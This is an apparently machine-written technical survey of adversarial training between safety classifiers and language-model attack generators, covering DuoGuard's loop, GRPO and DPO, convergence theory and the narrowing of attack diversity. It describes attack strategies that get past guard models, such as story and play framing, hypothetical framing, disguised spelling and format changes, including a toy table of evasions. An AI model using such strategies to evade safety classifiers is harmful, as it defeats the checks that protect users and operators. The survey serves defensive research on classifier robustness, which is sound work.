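# Adversarial training of safety classifiers against generated attacks: convergence and loss of attack diversity

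## How a safety classifier is trained against a model that writes attacks

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, reads a prompt, a reply or a proposed action and labels it safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots and software agents use one alongside the main model to block harmful requests or actions. Most classifiers learn from a fixed collection of labelled examples, which becomes outdated as people who want to get past the classifier keep changing their wording.

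Adversarial training is meant to keep supplying the classifier with new examples. A second language model, the attacker, writes text that the classifier mislabels. The classifier trains on its mistakes, the attacker trains on the attacks that got through, and the cycle repeats. Researchers want to know whether this process converges, and whether the attacker keeps producing different attacks or ends up repeating a few.

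Concern about the variety of attacks predates the training loop. In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) tested attack methods on a classifier of toxic comments. They scored each attack on whether it fooled the classifier and whether it represented a type of harm not seen before. Swapping words mostly failed to fool the classifier. Prompting a language model for attacks worked better, but the results were mostly variations on known harms, and the best prompting method met both criteria only 5% of the time.

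### One round of the loop

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, describe the loop in full for DuoGuard, a small multilingual classifier. One round goes like this:

1. Take seed examples, which are real texts with a known label, safe or unsafe.
2. For each seed, the attacker writes several variants (eight in DuoGuard) that should keep the seed's label.
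3. A filter checks that the label still holds. In DuoGuard an untrained copy of the attacker scores each variant for harm from 1 to 5. Variants of a safe seed survive at 2 or below, and variants of an unsafe seed at 3 or above. The filter also drops refusals and variants whose length differs from the seed's by more than 200 characters.
4. The classifier labels the survivors.
5. The variants it got wrong join its training data, with the correct label.
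6. The attacker trains towards the variants that the classifier got wrong and away from those it got right.

Suppose a classifier only has to flag requests for help opening a certain red cabinet. The unsafe seed is "Tell me how to open the red cabinet" and the safe seed is "Tell me how to open the blue cabinet". The attacker writes five variants of each.

| | Variant | True label | Classifier's label | Result |
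|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain how to open the red cabinet. | unsafe | unsafe | caught |
| 2 | Write a story in which Ana explains how to open the red cabinet. | unsafe | safe | miss |
| 3 | Write a play in which Ben explains how to open the red cabinet. | unsafe | safe | miss |
| 4 | List the steps for opening the r-e-d cabinet. | unsafe | unsafe | caught |
| 5 | Write a story about a red cabinet. | safe (seed: unsafe) | safe | filter discards it |
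| 6 | Explain how to open the blue cabinet. | safe | safe | correct |
| 7 | How do I paint the red cabinet? | safe | unsafe | false alarm |
| 8 | My blue cabinet is stuck. How do I open it? | safe | safe | correct |
| 9 | Who made the red cabinet? | safe | safe | correct |
| 10 | How do I open the blue cabinet beside the red one? | safe | unsafe | false alarm |

Rows 2, 3, 7 and 10 go into the classifier's training data. The defence fails on two of the four valid unsafe variants, so the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks for which the defence fails, is 50%.

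Row 5 shows why the filter is needed. The classifier correctly called the text safe, but the seed has a different label, so without a filter the row would count as a successful attack. An attacker rewarded for it would shift towards writing harmless stories, and the classifier would learn to flag them. Training also needs the false alarms, because a classifier trained only on missed attacks could do well by flagging everything.

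DuoGuard's filter is itself a language model, and when it makes a mistake, the classifier learns a wrong label. Others use stricter checks. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, count a rewritten request as an attack only if it stays on topic and draws a reply from a frozen target model that a separate frozen classifier judges harmful. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, train a guard that reads an agent's proposed tool calls. They execute each call in a sandbox, discard any case that a coded rule (such as no transfer above $500) cannot decide, and balance violating and compliant calls. However, they update only their attacker's archive of written strategies, not its weights, so their results have limited bearing on how reward changes an attacker.

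In much of the research, the model under attack is a chat model that should refuse, rather than a classifier. "Defender" refers to both. When the defender is a chat model, the attacker has no label to preserve. Instead, a judge, usually another model, uses the reply to determine whether the attack worked. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. Its standard setup alternates between training the attacker and training the defender every ten training steps, keeping the other frozen.

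### The shared objective

Leave out the engineering and both players are pulling on one number. Write $y$ for the true label, $\tilde{x}$ for a text that the attacker generates, $\phi$ for the attacker's parameters and $\theta$ for the classifier's. Then the game is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})\right]$$

The bracket is the classification loss. The loss is about 0.1 when the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1. Training updates the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average loss on generated text, and the attacker's parameters $\phi$ to increase it. When $\theta$ moves down the gradient of this average loss and $\phi$ moves up it, the procedure is called gradient descent-ascent. Whether it converges depends partly on the two step sizes.

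Real training only approximates this. Deng and colleagues retrain their classifier from scratch each round on the seeds and all the misses collected so far, so it never trains against the current attacker alone. Pahwa and colleagues describe their game as non-zero-sum because an attack that fails the validity check earns nothing, no matter how badly it fools the defender.

### How a language model learns from reward

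The classifier is trained by ordinary supervised learning. Training the attacker is harder, because the classifier's verdict comes only after the whole text is finished, and gradients can't pass back through a choice of words. Policy-gradient methods use trial and error instead. The attacker writes a text and receives a reward. Training then makes each token (word or piece of a word) in that text slightly more likely if the reward was above a baseline, and slightly less likely if it was below.

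Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same request. The attacker writes a group of attacks, and each attack $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Take the five variants of the unsafe cabinet seed, with reward 1 for a miss and 0 for anything else, including the discarded row 5. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so the story and the play each get +1.22 and the other three get −0.82. Notice that the play earns exactly as much as the story, although it is nearly the same attack. Nothing in the formula pays for being different.

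The attacker learns nothing from a group in which every attack fails or every attack works, because all the advantages are zero. Such groups are common early in training. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker with GRPO against a chat model and found that the share of groups providing any signal rose from 39% to 89% over training. Graded rewards help with this problem. In an illustration from Pahwa and colleagues, a committee of frozen guards has an average confidence of 0.71 that one rewritten prompt should be blocked and 0.24 that another should be, so the two attacks earn rewards of 0.29 and 0.76.

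Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no numerical reward, only pairs: for the same request, a preferred text $w$ and a dispreferred text $l$. It minimises a loss that shrinks as the following quantity grows:

$$\beta\log\frac{p_\phi(w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(w)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\phi(l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(l)}$$

$p_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, normally the attacker before training. The model therefore has to raise the preferred text's probability, relative to its starting value, by more than the dispreferred text's. DuoGuard trains its attacker this way, and a suitable pair would have row 2 as the preferred text and row 1 as the dispreferred text. DPO can also train a defender. Tava used it on the chat model, with a short refusal as the preferred text and the harmful answer as the dispreferred text.

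The reference model also appears in the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the penalty subtracts $\beta$ times that distance from the attacker's reward. It works as a leash that stops the attacker from wandering into gibberish that happens to score well. Deng and colleagues include it in their version of the shared objective and show what the attacker's ideal update then looks like:

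$$p_{\text{new}}(\tilde{x})\ \propto\ p_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{x})\,\exp\!\left(\text{loss}(\tilde{x})/\beta\right)$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two attacks, which cause losses of 2 and 1. With $\beta=1$, the updated attacker writes the stronger attack about 2.7 times as often as the weaker one, and with $\beta=0.1$, about 22,000 times as often. A weak penalty therefore allows the attacker to write its best attack almost every time, even if training works perfectly. The values of $\beta$ in actual runs cannot be used directly in this formula, because GRPO rescales the rewards, but they tend to be small. Tava uses 0.005, and Pahwa and colleagues use 0.02 for the attacker, half the defender's value.

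### What "converged" can mean

Researchers use "convergence" to mean several different things, which explains much of the apparent disagreement about whether adversarial training converges.

Strictly, convergence means that the parameters (or, in some theorems, the probability distributions they produce) approach a fixed point and stay there. When the parameters stop changing in a training run, this is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because a learning rate that falls to zero will stop them wherever they are.

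"Convergence" often means that the reward curves have gone flat. Bullwinkel and colleagues use it this way when they report that the rewards of their attacker and chat-model defender fluctuate "until converging after around 500 steps".

A Nash equilibrium asks for more. It is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Writing $F$ for the shared objective and stars for the equilibrium pair,

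$$F(\phi,\theta^*)\ \le\ F(\phi^*,\theta^*)\ \le\ F(\phi^*,\theta)\quad\text{for all }\phi,\theta$$

The left half means that no other attacker does better against this classifier, and the right half means that no other classifier does better against this attacker. One can test this by freezing one side, training the other hard, and checking whether it improves. Even at a true equilibrium, the attacker may still succeed often. If the objective includes a KL penalty, the guarantee applies to the attacker's score after the penalty for straying from the reference model, so a real adversary, who faces no such penalty, may do better.

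Training can also converge in its time average, even if the classifier and the attacker never stop changing. Two rock-paper-scissors players who keep reacting to each other's last move can cycle forever, while the share of each move over the whole match settles at a third. A classifier and an attacker could behave the same way. But the average describes a mixture of all the classifiers produced during training, and the one saved at the end might come from any point in the cycle.

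Developers mostly care about a different kind of convergence, which is when detection stops improving on held-out attacks that neither player trained on. A single paper can use the word in more than one sense. Deng and colleagues prove convergence to a Nash equilibrium under stated conditions, and later write that performance "converges" by the second iteration, meaning that the classifier's scores in French, Spanish and German have drawn close together and are nearing the English score.

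A flat reward curve can mean either that the attacker is stuck or that the attacker and defender are improving at the same pace. Pahwa and colleagues show the second case in a version of their system where the defender reviews code changes. The attacker's evasion rate stayed at around 0.14 against the current defender but rose from 0.19 to 0.37 against the original defender. The defender also improved against the original attacker. They warn that a defender's training reward keeps rising when the attacker stalls, so they measure progress against past opponents and an outside attacker.

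Cross-play gives a fuller picture by testing every saved attacker against every saved defender. The appendix to *FORK* (2026) has a small example with four updates on each side. Averaged over all the attackers, the guardrail's ASR fell from 51.0% to 32.7% in its first two updates and then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Each new attacker still did slightly better than its predecessor against the guardrail it had trained on, by 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 points. These gains suggest that the plateau was not an equilibrium, but the evidence is weak because the comparison used only 65 pairs, so the smaller gains come to about one pair each and the largest to about three.

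### How attacks narrow

"Loss of diversity" is just as loose a term. The attacker writes variants of given seeds or requests, so the topics are mostly fixed in advance, but the range of ways of asking can shrink. It can shrink in different ways, which need different measurements. All the figures below come from attackers trained against a chat model.

The attacker may use fewer strategies as training continues. Tava sorted successful attacks into seven families, such as role play, disguised spelling and hypothetical framing (presenting the request as fiction or a thought experiment). In the last four updates of one run, hypothetical framing made up 79% to 85% of successful attacks.

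The attacking model may also keep its strategies but write near-copies within each, as with the story and the play about the cabinet. Counting strategies cannot detect this, so Tava also measured how similar the attacks on each request were, using numerical representations of their meaning. The share of near-duplicates rose from 0–4.5% before training to 13–21% after it. Diversity across strategies can also increase while diversity within them falls. A follow-up paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), reports a run in which the mix of strategies became more even while the average distance between attacks using the same strategy on the same request fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

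The attacker may also switch from one dominant attack to another. In the runs of the first study, requests to put the content in another format (a translation, a list, a piece of code) began as the most common family of successful attacks, but hypothetical framing later overtook them. In this case, the attacks vary little at any one moment but more when pooled over the whole run. It therefore matters whether old attacks stay in the classifier's training data, as they do in DuoGuard, or are dropped after the round that produced them. The defender learning to block each attack cannot fully explain the switching, because Tava also ran an attacker against a defender that never changed, and the most common family still alternated between hypothetical framing and format changes.

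## What min-max theory proves about alternating updates and step sizes

The game between classifier and attacker, with its single shared loss, is a min-max problem. Many theorems describe when gradient descent-ascent (GDA) solves such problems. Most of them depend on each player's step size and the order in which the players update, both of which the developer sets by hand. The main difficulties already appear in a game where each player controls only one number.

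### A game with two attacks

Suppose there are only two attacks, A and B. The classifier detects A with probability $1/2+x$ and B with probability $1/2-x$, so a gain on one attack is a loss on the other. The attacker writes A with probability $1/2+y$ and B the rest of the time. Both $x$ and $y$ lie between −1/2 and 1/2, and the attack success rate is

$$f(x,y)=\left(\tfrac12+y\right)\left(\tfrac12-x\right)+\left(\tfrac12-y\right)\left(\tfrac12+x\right)=\tfrac12-2xy$$

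If the attacker favours A, the classifier lowers $f$ by shifting towards A, and the attacker then raises $f$ again by shifting towards B. The only Nash equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where the attacker writes both attacks equally often and half of its attempts succeed.

Write $\eta_x$ and $\eta_y$ for the two step sizes. When both players move at once, a step of GDA is

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+2\eta_x y,\qquad y_{\text{new}}=y-2\eta_y x$$

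Squaring these and adding them up gives

$$\frac{x_{\text{new}}^2}{\eta_x}+\frac{y_{\text{new}}^2}{\eta_y}=(1+4\eta_x\eta_y)\left(\frac{x^2}{\eta_x}+\frac{y^2}{\eta_y}\right)$$

The bracket on the right is a squared distance from the equilibrium, with each coordinate weighted by its player's step size. The distance itself grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+4\eta_x\eta_y}$ at every step, or about 2% when both step sizes are 0.1. Starting from $x=0$ and $y=0.1$, the players spiral outward, circling the equilibrium about once every 32 steps. On the 86th step, the classifier's probability of detecting A would have to drop below zero. Clipping the probabilities only makes the players circle along the edge of the allowed range. Changing the ratio of the step sizes doesn't help either, because the growth factor depends only on their product.

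Real training usually alternates, so that the attacker responds to the classifier's new position:

$$y_{\text{new}}=y-2\eta_y x_{\text{new}}$$

Now the quantity $\eta_y x^2+\eta_x y^2+2\eta_x\eta_y xy$ stays constant. When $\eta_x\eta_y$ is below 1, this describes an ellipse, and the players move around it forever without converging to the equilibrium or diverging from it. When the product is above 1, the swings grow.

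The same calculation applies to training in blocks, such as the ten-step alternation of Bullwinkel and colleagues. The gradient in this game doesn't change while the opponent is frozen, so a block of ten steps has the same effect as one step ten times as long. With step sizes of 0.1, blocks of nine steps on each side still circle, blocks of ten bring the product to exactly 1, and blocks of eleven diverge.

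The circling is hard to see in a plot of the attack success rate. On an orbit of radius 0.1, the classifier's detection rate for A swings between roughly 40% and 60%, but the attack success rate stays between about 49% and 51%. A developer who looked only at that plot would probably conclude that training had converged.

### Averaging and looking ahead

Averaging the classifier over rounds fixes the alternating version. Summing the attacker's updates over $T$ rounds shows that the average of $x$ equals $(y_0-y_T)/(2\eta_yT)$. Since $y_0$ and $y_T$ differ by at most 1, the average is within 0.005 of zero after 1,000 rounds with a step size of 0.1. The players keep circling, but the average classifier detects both attacks almost equally well. Averaging doesn't fix the simultaneous version with fixed steps, because the swings grow faster than averaging can cancel them. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020),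 in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, note that the players' latest strategies in such a game always end up at the boundary unless the method includes averaging or some other aid.

The extragradient method makes the players themselves converge. Each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, then goes back and takes the real step using that gradient, in effect responding to where the opponent is about to be. With both step sizes at 0.1, the distance from equilibrium now shrinks by about 2% a step, and the players converge whenever the common step size is below 1/2. Optimistic gradient methods get nearly the same effect with fewer new gradients by reusing the previous step's gradient as the forecast. This would help an attack generator, because each new gradient requires judging another batch of attacks.

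Both look-ahead methods need fairly accurate gradients. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, point out that noise undermines the methods' convergence even in games as simple as this one, unless the developer controls it, for example with variance reduction or a special schedule of step sizes. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2026) combines half-steps with a regulariser to handle noisy gradients. It applies to convex-concave problems, in which the classifier's loss is straight or curves upward in the classifier's parameters, and the attacker's objective is straight or curves downward in the attacker's.

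### What a penalty on the attacker changes

Now add the KL penalty that many attackers train with, and suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often. For small $y$, the KL divergence from it is about $2y^2$, so a penalty of strength $\beta$ turns the objective into

$$f_\beta(x,y)=\tfrac12-2xy-2\beta y^2$$

The classifier's update stays the same. The attacker's simultaneous update becomes $y_{\text{new}}=y-2\eta_yx-4\beta\eta_yy$, and the extra term pulls it back towards an even mix. Whether that pull is strong enough depends on the matrix that carries one pair $(x,y)$ to the next:

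$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\eta_x\\-2\eta_y&1-4\beta\eta_y\end{pmatrix}$$

Repeated steps shrink every starting point to zero exactly when both eigenvalues of $M$ are smaller than 1 in size. For a two-by-two matrix with trace $T$ and determinant $D$, this means $D<1$ and $|T|<1+D$. Here $T=2-4\beta\eta_y$ and $D=1-4\eta_y(\beta-\eta_x)$, which gives two conditions:

$$\eta_x<\beta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\eta_y(2\beta-\eta_x)<1$$

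The classifier's step has to be smaller than the penalty strength, and the attacker's step must be small enough not to overshoot.

The ratio of the step sizes doesn't determine on its own whether training converges. With $\beta=0.05$, step sizes of 0.01 for the classifier and 0.1 for the attacker meet both conditions. Step sizes of 0.1 and 1 have the same ratio, 10, but fail the condition on the classifier. Training also converges when both step sizes are 0.01, a ratio of 1.

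For alternating updates, the same calculation gives a different result, a single condition $\eta_y(2\beta+\eta_x)<1$, which the pair (0.1, 1) easily meets. The table shows the average factor by which the distance from equilibrium changes per round.

| Penalty β | Classifier's step | Attacker's step | Simultaneous | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.020 (diverges) | 1.000 (circles) |
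| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.992 (converges) | 0.990 (converges) |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.095 (diverges) | 0.894 (converges) |

The penalty can shift the equilibrium. If the reference model writes A 90% of the time and $\beta=0.05$, the attacker still writes A and B equally often at equilibrium, but the classifier detects A about 55% of the time and B about 45%. An adversary with no penalty could write only B and succeed about 55% of the time, so the penalty stabilizes training but makes the classifier slightly less protective.

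### How slow the classifier has to be

A real classifier has millions of parameters or more, and its loss is not convex in them. The best-known theorems for this setting allow the classifier's side to be nonconvex but restrict the attacker's side. Lin and colleagues assume that the gradient of $f$ changes by at most $\ell$ times the distance moved, that the attacker chooses from a convex and bounded set, and that $f$ is strongly concave in the attacker's variables. Strong concavity means that $f$ curves downward by at least some $\mu>0$ in every direction, so the attacker always has exactly one best response. The condition number $\kappa=\ell/\mu$ increases as this curvature weakens. In the penalised game $\mu=4\beta$, so $\kappa$ is about 10 when $\beta=0.05$ and about 100 when $\beta=0.005$.

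Under these assumptions, they prove that GDA works if the attacker's step size is of order $1/\ell$ and the classifier's is of order $1/(\kappa^2\ell)$. The attacker's step is therefore larger by a factor of order $\kappa^2$. With $\kappa=100$, that factor is 10,000 up to a constant, so if the attacker's step is 0.001, the classifier's is about 0.0000001.

The large ratio comes from how far the attacker has to travel. Its best response can move up to $\kappa$ times as far as the classifier does. In the penalised game the best response to $x$ is $y=-x/(2\beta)$, so with $\beta=0.05$ the attacker's target moves ten times as far as the classifier. If the classifier moves slowly enough, the attacker stays close to its target on average, and the classifier's gradient is then close to the gradient of the worst-case loss

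$$\Phi(x)=\max_y f(x,y)$$

Lin and colleagues show that the attacker's squared lag shrinks by a constant factor at each step, apart from a small increase caused by the classifier's movement. GDA then behaves like ordinary gradient descent on $\Phi$ with a small error.

The method finds an ε-stationary point of $\Phi$, meaning a classifier at which the slope of $\Phi$ is at most $\varepsilon$. In the penalised game, $\Phi(x)=1/2+x^2/(2\beta)$, so for $\beta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ an ε-stationary classifier has detection rates within half a percentage point of 50%. Finding such a point takes on the order of $\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ gradient steps, or $\kappa^3/\varepsilon^4$ sampled gradients if the gradients are noisy. For $\kappa=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring the other constants, that is a million steps or ten billion sampled gradients.

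The theorem guarantees only that training passes through such a classifier. The algorithm in the proof returns a classifier drawn at random from the whole run, and the final one might be worse. The guarantee also doesn't cover the attacker, which can still be changing a lot when the classifier has almost stopped changing. A flat slope doesn't mean a low worst-case loss, since $\Phi$ can have many flat points and finding the lowest is NP-hard in general. In the two-attack game, the stationary classifier is the best one available, and half of all attacks still get past it.

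Without the penalty, $f$ is only concave in $y$ (in fact linear), and the best response can jump. If the classifier is even slightly better at A, the attacker should write only B, and vice versa. The worst-case loss becomes $1/2+|x|$, which has a kink at the equilibrium, so its slope isn't defined there. Lin and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version of $\Phi$, and an ε-stationary point now means a classifier close to one where $\Phi$ is nearly flat.

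For this case the ratio must be of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ when gradients are exact. Training takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ steps, or $\varepsilon^{-8}$ with noisy gradients, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the work by 64 or 256. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2025) extends the analysis to objectives that themselves have kinks, as networks with ReLU units do. It also describes later work by others that proves similar results for alternating updates.

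Does training really need a ratio as large as $\kappa^2$? The penalised game converges at a ratio of 1, so plainly not every game does. The theorem has to cover the worst game that meets its assumptions. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, settles the matter for a slightly broader class. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition replaces strong concavity with the requirement

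$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_yf(x,y)\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\,\bigl(\Phi(x)-f(x,y)\bigr)$$

Under this condition, the attacker's gradient is large whenever the attacker is far below its best performance. The attacker may have several equally good responses, but it cannot get stuck at a worse one.

Ha proves that a fixed ratio of order $\kappa^2$ is both necessary and optimal. For any ratio well below that, and any schedule of step sizes that never increase, there is a game in which training can get stuck near a cycle. The classifier has only two parameters and the attacker five. The worst-case loss is bowl-shaped and the gradients are exact, yet the slope of that loss at the classifier's position never drops below a fixed level. This result covers both simultaneous and alternating updates, so alternation does not always prevent the failure, although it did for the pair (0.1, 1) above.

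A ratio that is too large slows the classifier's progress in proportion, and errors from noise in the attacker's gradient then take longer to remove than to create. Ha shows that even well-tuned GDA needs on the order of $\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps with exact gradients, whereas Smoothed-AGDA, an alternating method with an extra smoothing term, needs about $\kappa/\varepsilon^2$, a hundredfold difference when $\kappa=100$. Ha's trap uses an attacker that meets the PŁ condition but isn't strongly concave, so it doesn't rule out smaller ratios in the strongly concave case.

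In practice developers can't compute $\kappa$, and many optimizers choose their own step sizes from past gradients. *Orthogonal Updates for the Win* (2026), which analyses one such method, explains that this complicates the theory because one player must stay slower than the other, and that depends on both players' past gradients, so their step sizes can't be studied separately. The ratio of the two learning rates in a configuration file may therefore be quite different from the ratio in the theorems.

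Ratios much smaller than $\kappa^2$ can work well. Lin and colleagues trained image classifiers against penalised perturbations, with the penalty chosen to make the inner problem strongly concave. For the same training time, a step-size ratio of 20 gave better test accuracy than equal step sizes with 20 attacker steps per classifier step. This is some evidence for giving the classifier a smaller step size, but not for using $\kappa^2$ as the ratio in practice.

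### When neither side is well behaved

If the attacker is a neural network, $f$ is not concave in the attacker's parameters either. The theorems for this case are mostly local, meaning they describe training that starts close to a suitable point, and they give little information about whether training that starts elsewhere will get close to one.

The definition of a solution also has to change when the objective is not convex-concave. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, observe that the order of play matters in this setting. In adversarial training the classifier goes first and the attacker responds, so the classifier should be judged after the attacker has adapted. The paper therefore defines a local minimax point as one where the attacker can't improve by a small change, and the classifier can't improve by a small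 change once the attacker has made its best nearby response.

Their example is $f=-x^2+5xy-y^2$ at the origin. If the attacker stays at $y=0$, any movement by the classifier lowers the loss, so the origin isn't a Nash equilibrium. But if the attacker plays its best response, $y=2.5x$, the loss becomes $5.25x^2$, and any movement by the classifier raises it. The classifier therefore stays at the origin only if the attacker responds quickly enough. With very small steps, GDA converges to the origin exactly when the attacker's step size is larger than the classifier's.

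Jin and colleagues prove that, as the step-size ratio goes to infinity, the points to which gradient descent-ascent (GDA) can stably converge are exactly the strict local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. At any fixed ratio, some games have a local minimax point that repels GDA, and in others GDA converges to a point that is not optimal under either order of play.

A developer can't use an infinite ratio, but *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) shows that a finite one is enough. Every strict local minimax point has a threshold above which GDA is stable there. Every other stable resting point, again leaving out degenerate cases, has a threshold above which it becomes unstable. In one of the paper's examples, with two variables per player, the threshold is exactly 2.

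The thresholds can be much higher. Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, prove that a ratio just above the local condition number $\kappa$ is always enough near such a point, and that some games need it. Their hard case has one variable per player:

$$f(x,y)=-\frac{\mu}{2}y^2+Lxy-\frac{L}{2}x^2$$

With $\kappa=L/\mu$, GDA in the worst case fails to converge at any ratio up to $\kappa$, whatever the step size. For $\kappa=100$, this means convergence near the solution can require a ratio of a little over 100. The general theorem, which holds from any starting point, requires about 10,000. These results help explain why a slower classifier helps, but to choose a ratio from them, a developer would need to know the curvature at the solution before training.

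The best classifier may also not be a resting point of training. Jin and colleagues give the example $f=0.2xy-\cos y$, where the classifier chooses $x$ and the attacker chooses $y$ from a bounded range. The classifier's best choice is $x=0$, against which $y=\pi$ and $y=-\pi$ are equally good responses. Whichever one the attacker picks, the classifier's gradient is nonzero and pushes it away from $x=0$. This is another case of the two-attack problem, in which the classifier has to guard against two distant strategies but is trained only against the one in use.

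A stronger assumption avoids most of these problems. Jin and colleagues assume that before each classifier update, the attacker is trained to within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible attack. They prove that the classifier then approaches a nearly stationary point of the worst-case loss, with a remaining error proportional to $\varepsilon$, even though $f$ is neither convex nor concave. This assumption is hard to satisfy because an attacker can stop improving before it comes close to its global best.

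In the unpenalised two-attack game, it is easy to build an attacker that always plays its best response. Each classifier update moves $x$ by exactly $\eta_x$ towards zero, until $x$ steps back and forth across it. Meanwhile, the attacker switches between writing only A and only B. The classifier ends up almost where it should be, but the attacks have no variety at any moment. With the penalty, the best response is $y=-x/(2\beta)$, which approaches an even mix as the classifier settles.

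### Cycles that trap every standard method

It would be convenient if the look-ahead methods that fixed the two-attack game also worked in harder games. Hsieh and colleagues show that they often don't. They start from the game $xy$, which is the two-attack game up to constants, and add a tiny term:

$$\Phi(x,y)=xy+\varepsilon\left(\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4\right)$$

(Here $\Phi$ is the whole objective, not the worst-case loss.) In terms of attacks, the attacker gets a small bonus for favouring one attack over the other, but the bonus becomes a penalty if the preference grows too strong. For small $\varepsilon$, this creates a ring about 1.15 from the origin that attracts all nearby training runs. GDA, extragradient, optimistic methods, alternating updates and schedules with several steps per player all end up on the ring. No point on the ring is stationary. The origin is stationary but unstable,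 and runs that leave it end up on the ring.

They also construct a game with a stable solution that training will almost never find. A repelling cycle surrounds the solution and pushes away runs that approach from outside, and gradient noise makes the cycle even harder to cross. Averaging the parameters over a run is misleading here, because the average settles at a point that isn't stationary and so isn't a solution. The Adam optimizer fails on both games, and some adaptive methods tend towards points that are optimal for the opposite order of play.

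These are two-variable games designed to make the algorithms fail, and Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in large training runs. But the games do rule out a general guarantee that GDA or its common variants will converge. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020) reach a similar conclusion about local convergence in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*. Gradient methods can reach local minimax points where the curvature is non-degenerate, but they often fail elsewhere. A better algorithm won't remove the problem entirely, because finding even an approximate stationary point can be computationally intractable in games with no special structure.

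### Which player should be fast

In the theorems for robust classifiers, the attacker is the fast player. Lin and colleagues give the practical reason that the person running the training wants the classifier and uses the perturbations only to get it. A slow classifier facing a fast attacker in effect minimises its worst-case loss. A fast classifier would mostly adapt to the attacker's current output, and the guarantee would apply to the attacker instead.

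Advice from image generation seems to conflict with this. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. Heusel and colleagues (2017) popularized separate learning rates for GANs, with the discriminator learning faster. Others update the discriminator more often, and Hsieh and colleagues mention a common schedule of five discriminator updates for each generator update. A safety classifier resembles a discriminator because both label what another network produces, so copying the GAN recipe would make the classifier learn faster than the attack generator.

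But both recipes slow down the player the developer wants to keep, which is the generator in a GAN and the classifier in adversarial training for safety. Jin and colleagues describe this as an order of play, in which the generator or classifier goes first and the other player should have time to respond. They add that, for small step sizes, a step-size ratio of ten is essentially equivalent to ten attacker updates for each classifier update, so a developer can set the relative speed by changing the number of updates instead of the learning rates.

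GAN practice is divided on step sizes. Fiez and Ratliff found that the ratio of step sizes markedly affected image quality on two standard datasets, and that the best ratio depended on how strongly they regularised the discriminator. Li and colleagues trained satisfactory generators with equal step sizes of 0.001.

*Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics* (Doan, 2021) gives another argument for a fast attacker, but it transfers less well. The paper puts the maximising player on the fast timescale because that player's problem is often the easier one in the settings studied. If both players satisfy the PŁ condition, a continuous-time version of GDA then converges exponentially to the global solution, again with a ratio of order $\kappa^2$. A language-model attacker learns by trial and error, so its problem is probably harder than the classifier's. Giving both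 the same number of updates could easily leave the attacker as the slow player.

Some training loops are designed so that the classifier adapts faster than the attacker. DuoGuard, for example, retrains its classifier from scratch, so the classifier can adapt almost fully before the attacker moves again. The theorems that assume a slow classifier don't cover this schedule, and the convergence proof by Deng and colleagues relies on other conditions.

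A developer might want to keep both models, for instance to test later classifiers with the attacker. For convex-concave games, Lin and colleagues suggest training twice, once with a fast attacker to obtain the classifier and once with a fast classifier to obtain the attacker. The slower models from the two runs form an approximate Nash equilibrium, although they never trained against each other.

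## Convergence theorems for classifiers and attack generators

The theorems on gradient descent-ascent cover games in general, but Deng and colleagues prove a result for the loop that trains the classifier and the attacker. With a suitable KL penalty, the two converge to a Nash equilibrium from any starting point. Each player switches directly to its best response to the other's latest strategy instead of taking small gradient steps, so there are no step sizes to set, and the outcome depends on the penalty strength $\beta$.

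### The DuoGuard theorem

The objective is the shared loss with the penalty included:

$$\min_{p_\theta}\ \max_{p_\phi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The attacker directly chooses the probability of writing each possible text for every seed, and the classifier directly chooses the probability of each label for every text. The objective is concave in the attacker's probabilities and convex in the classifier's, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

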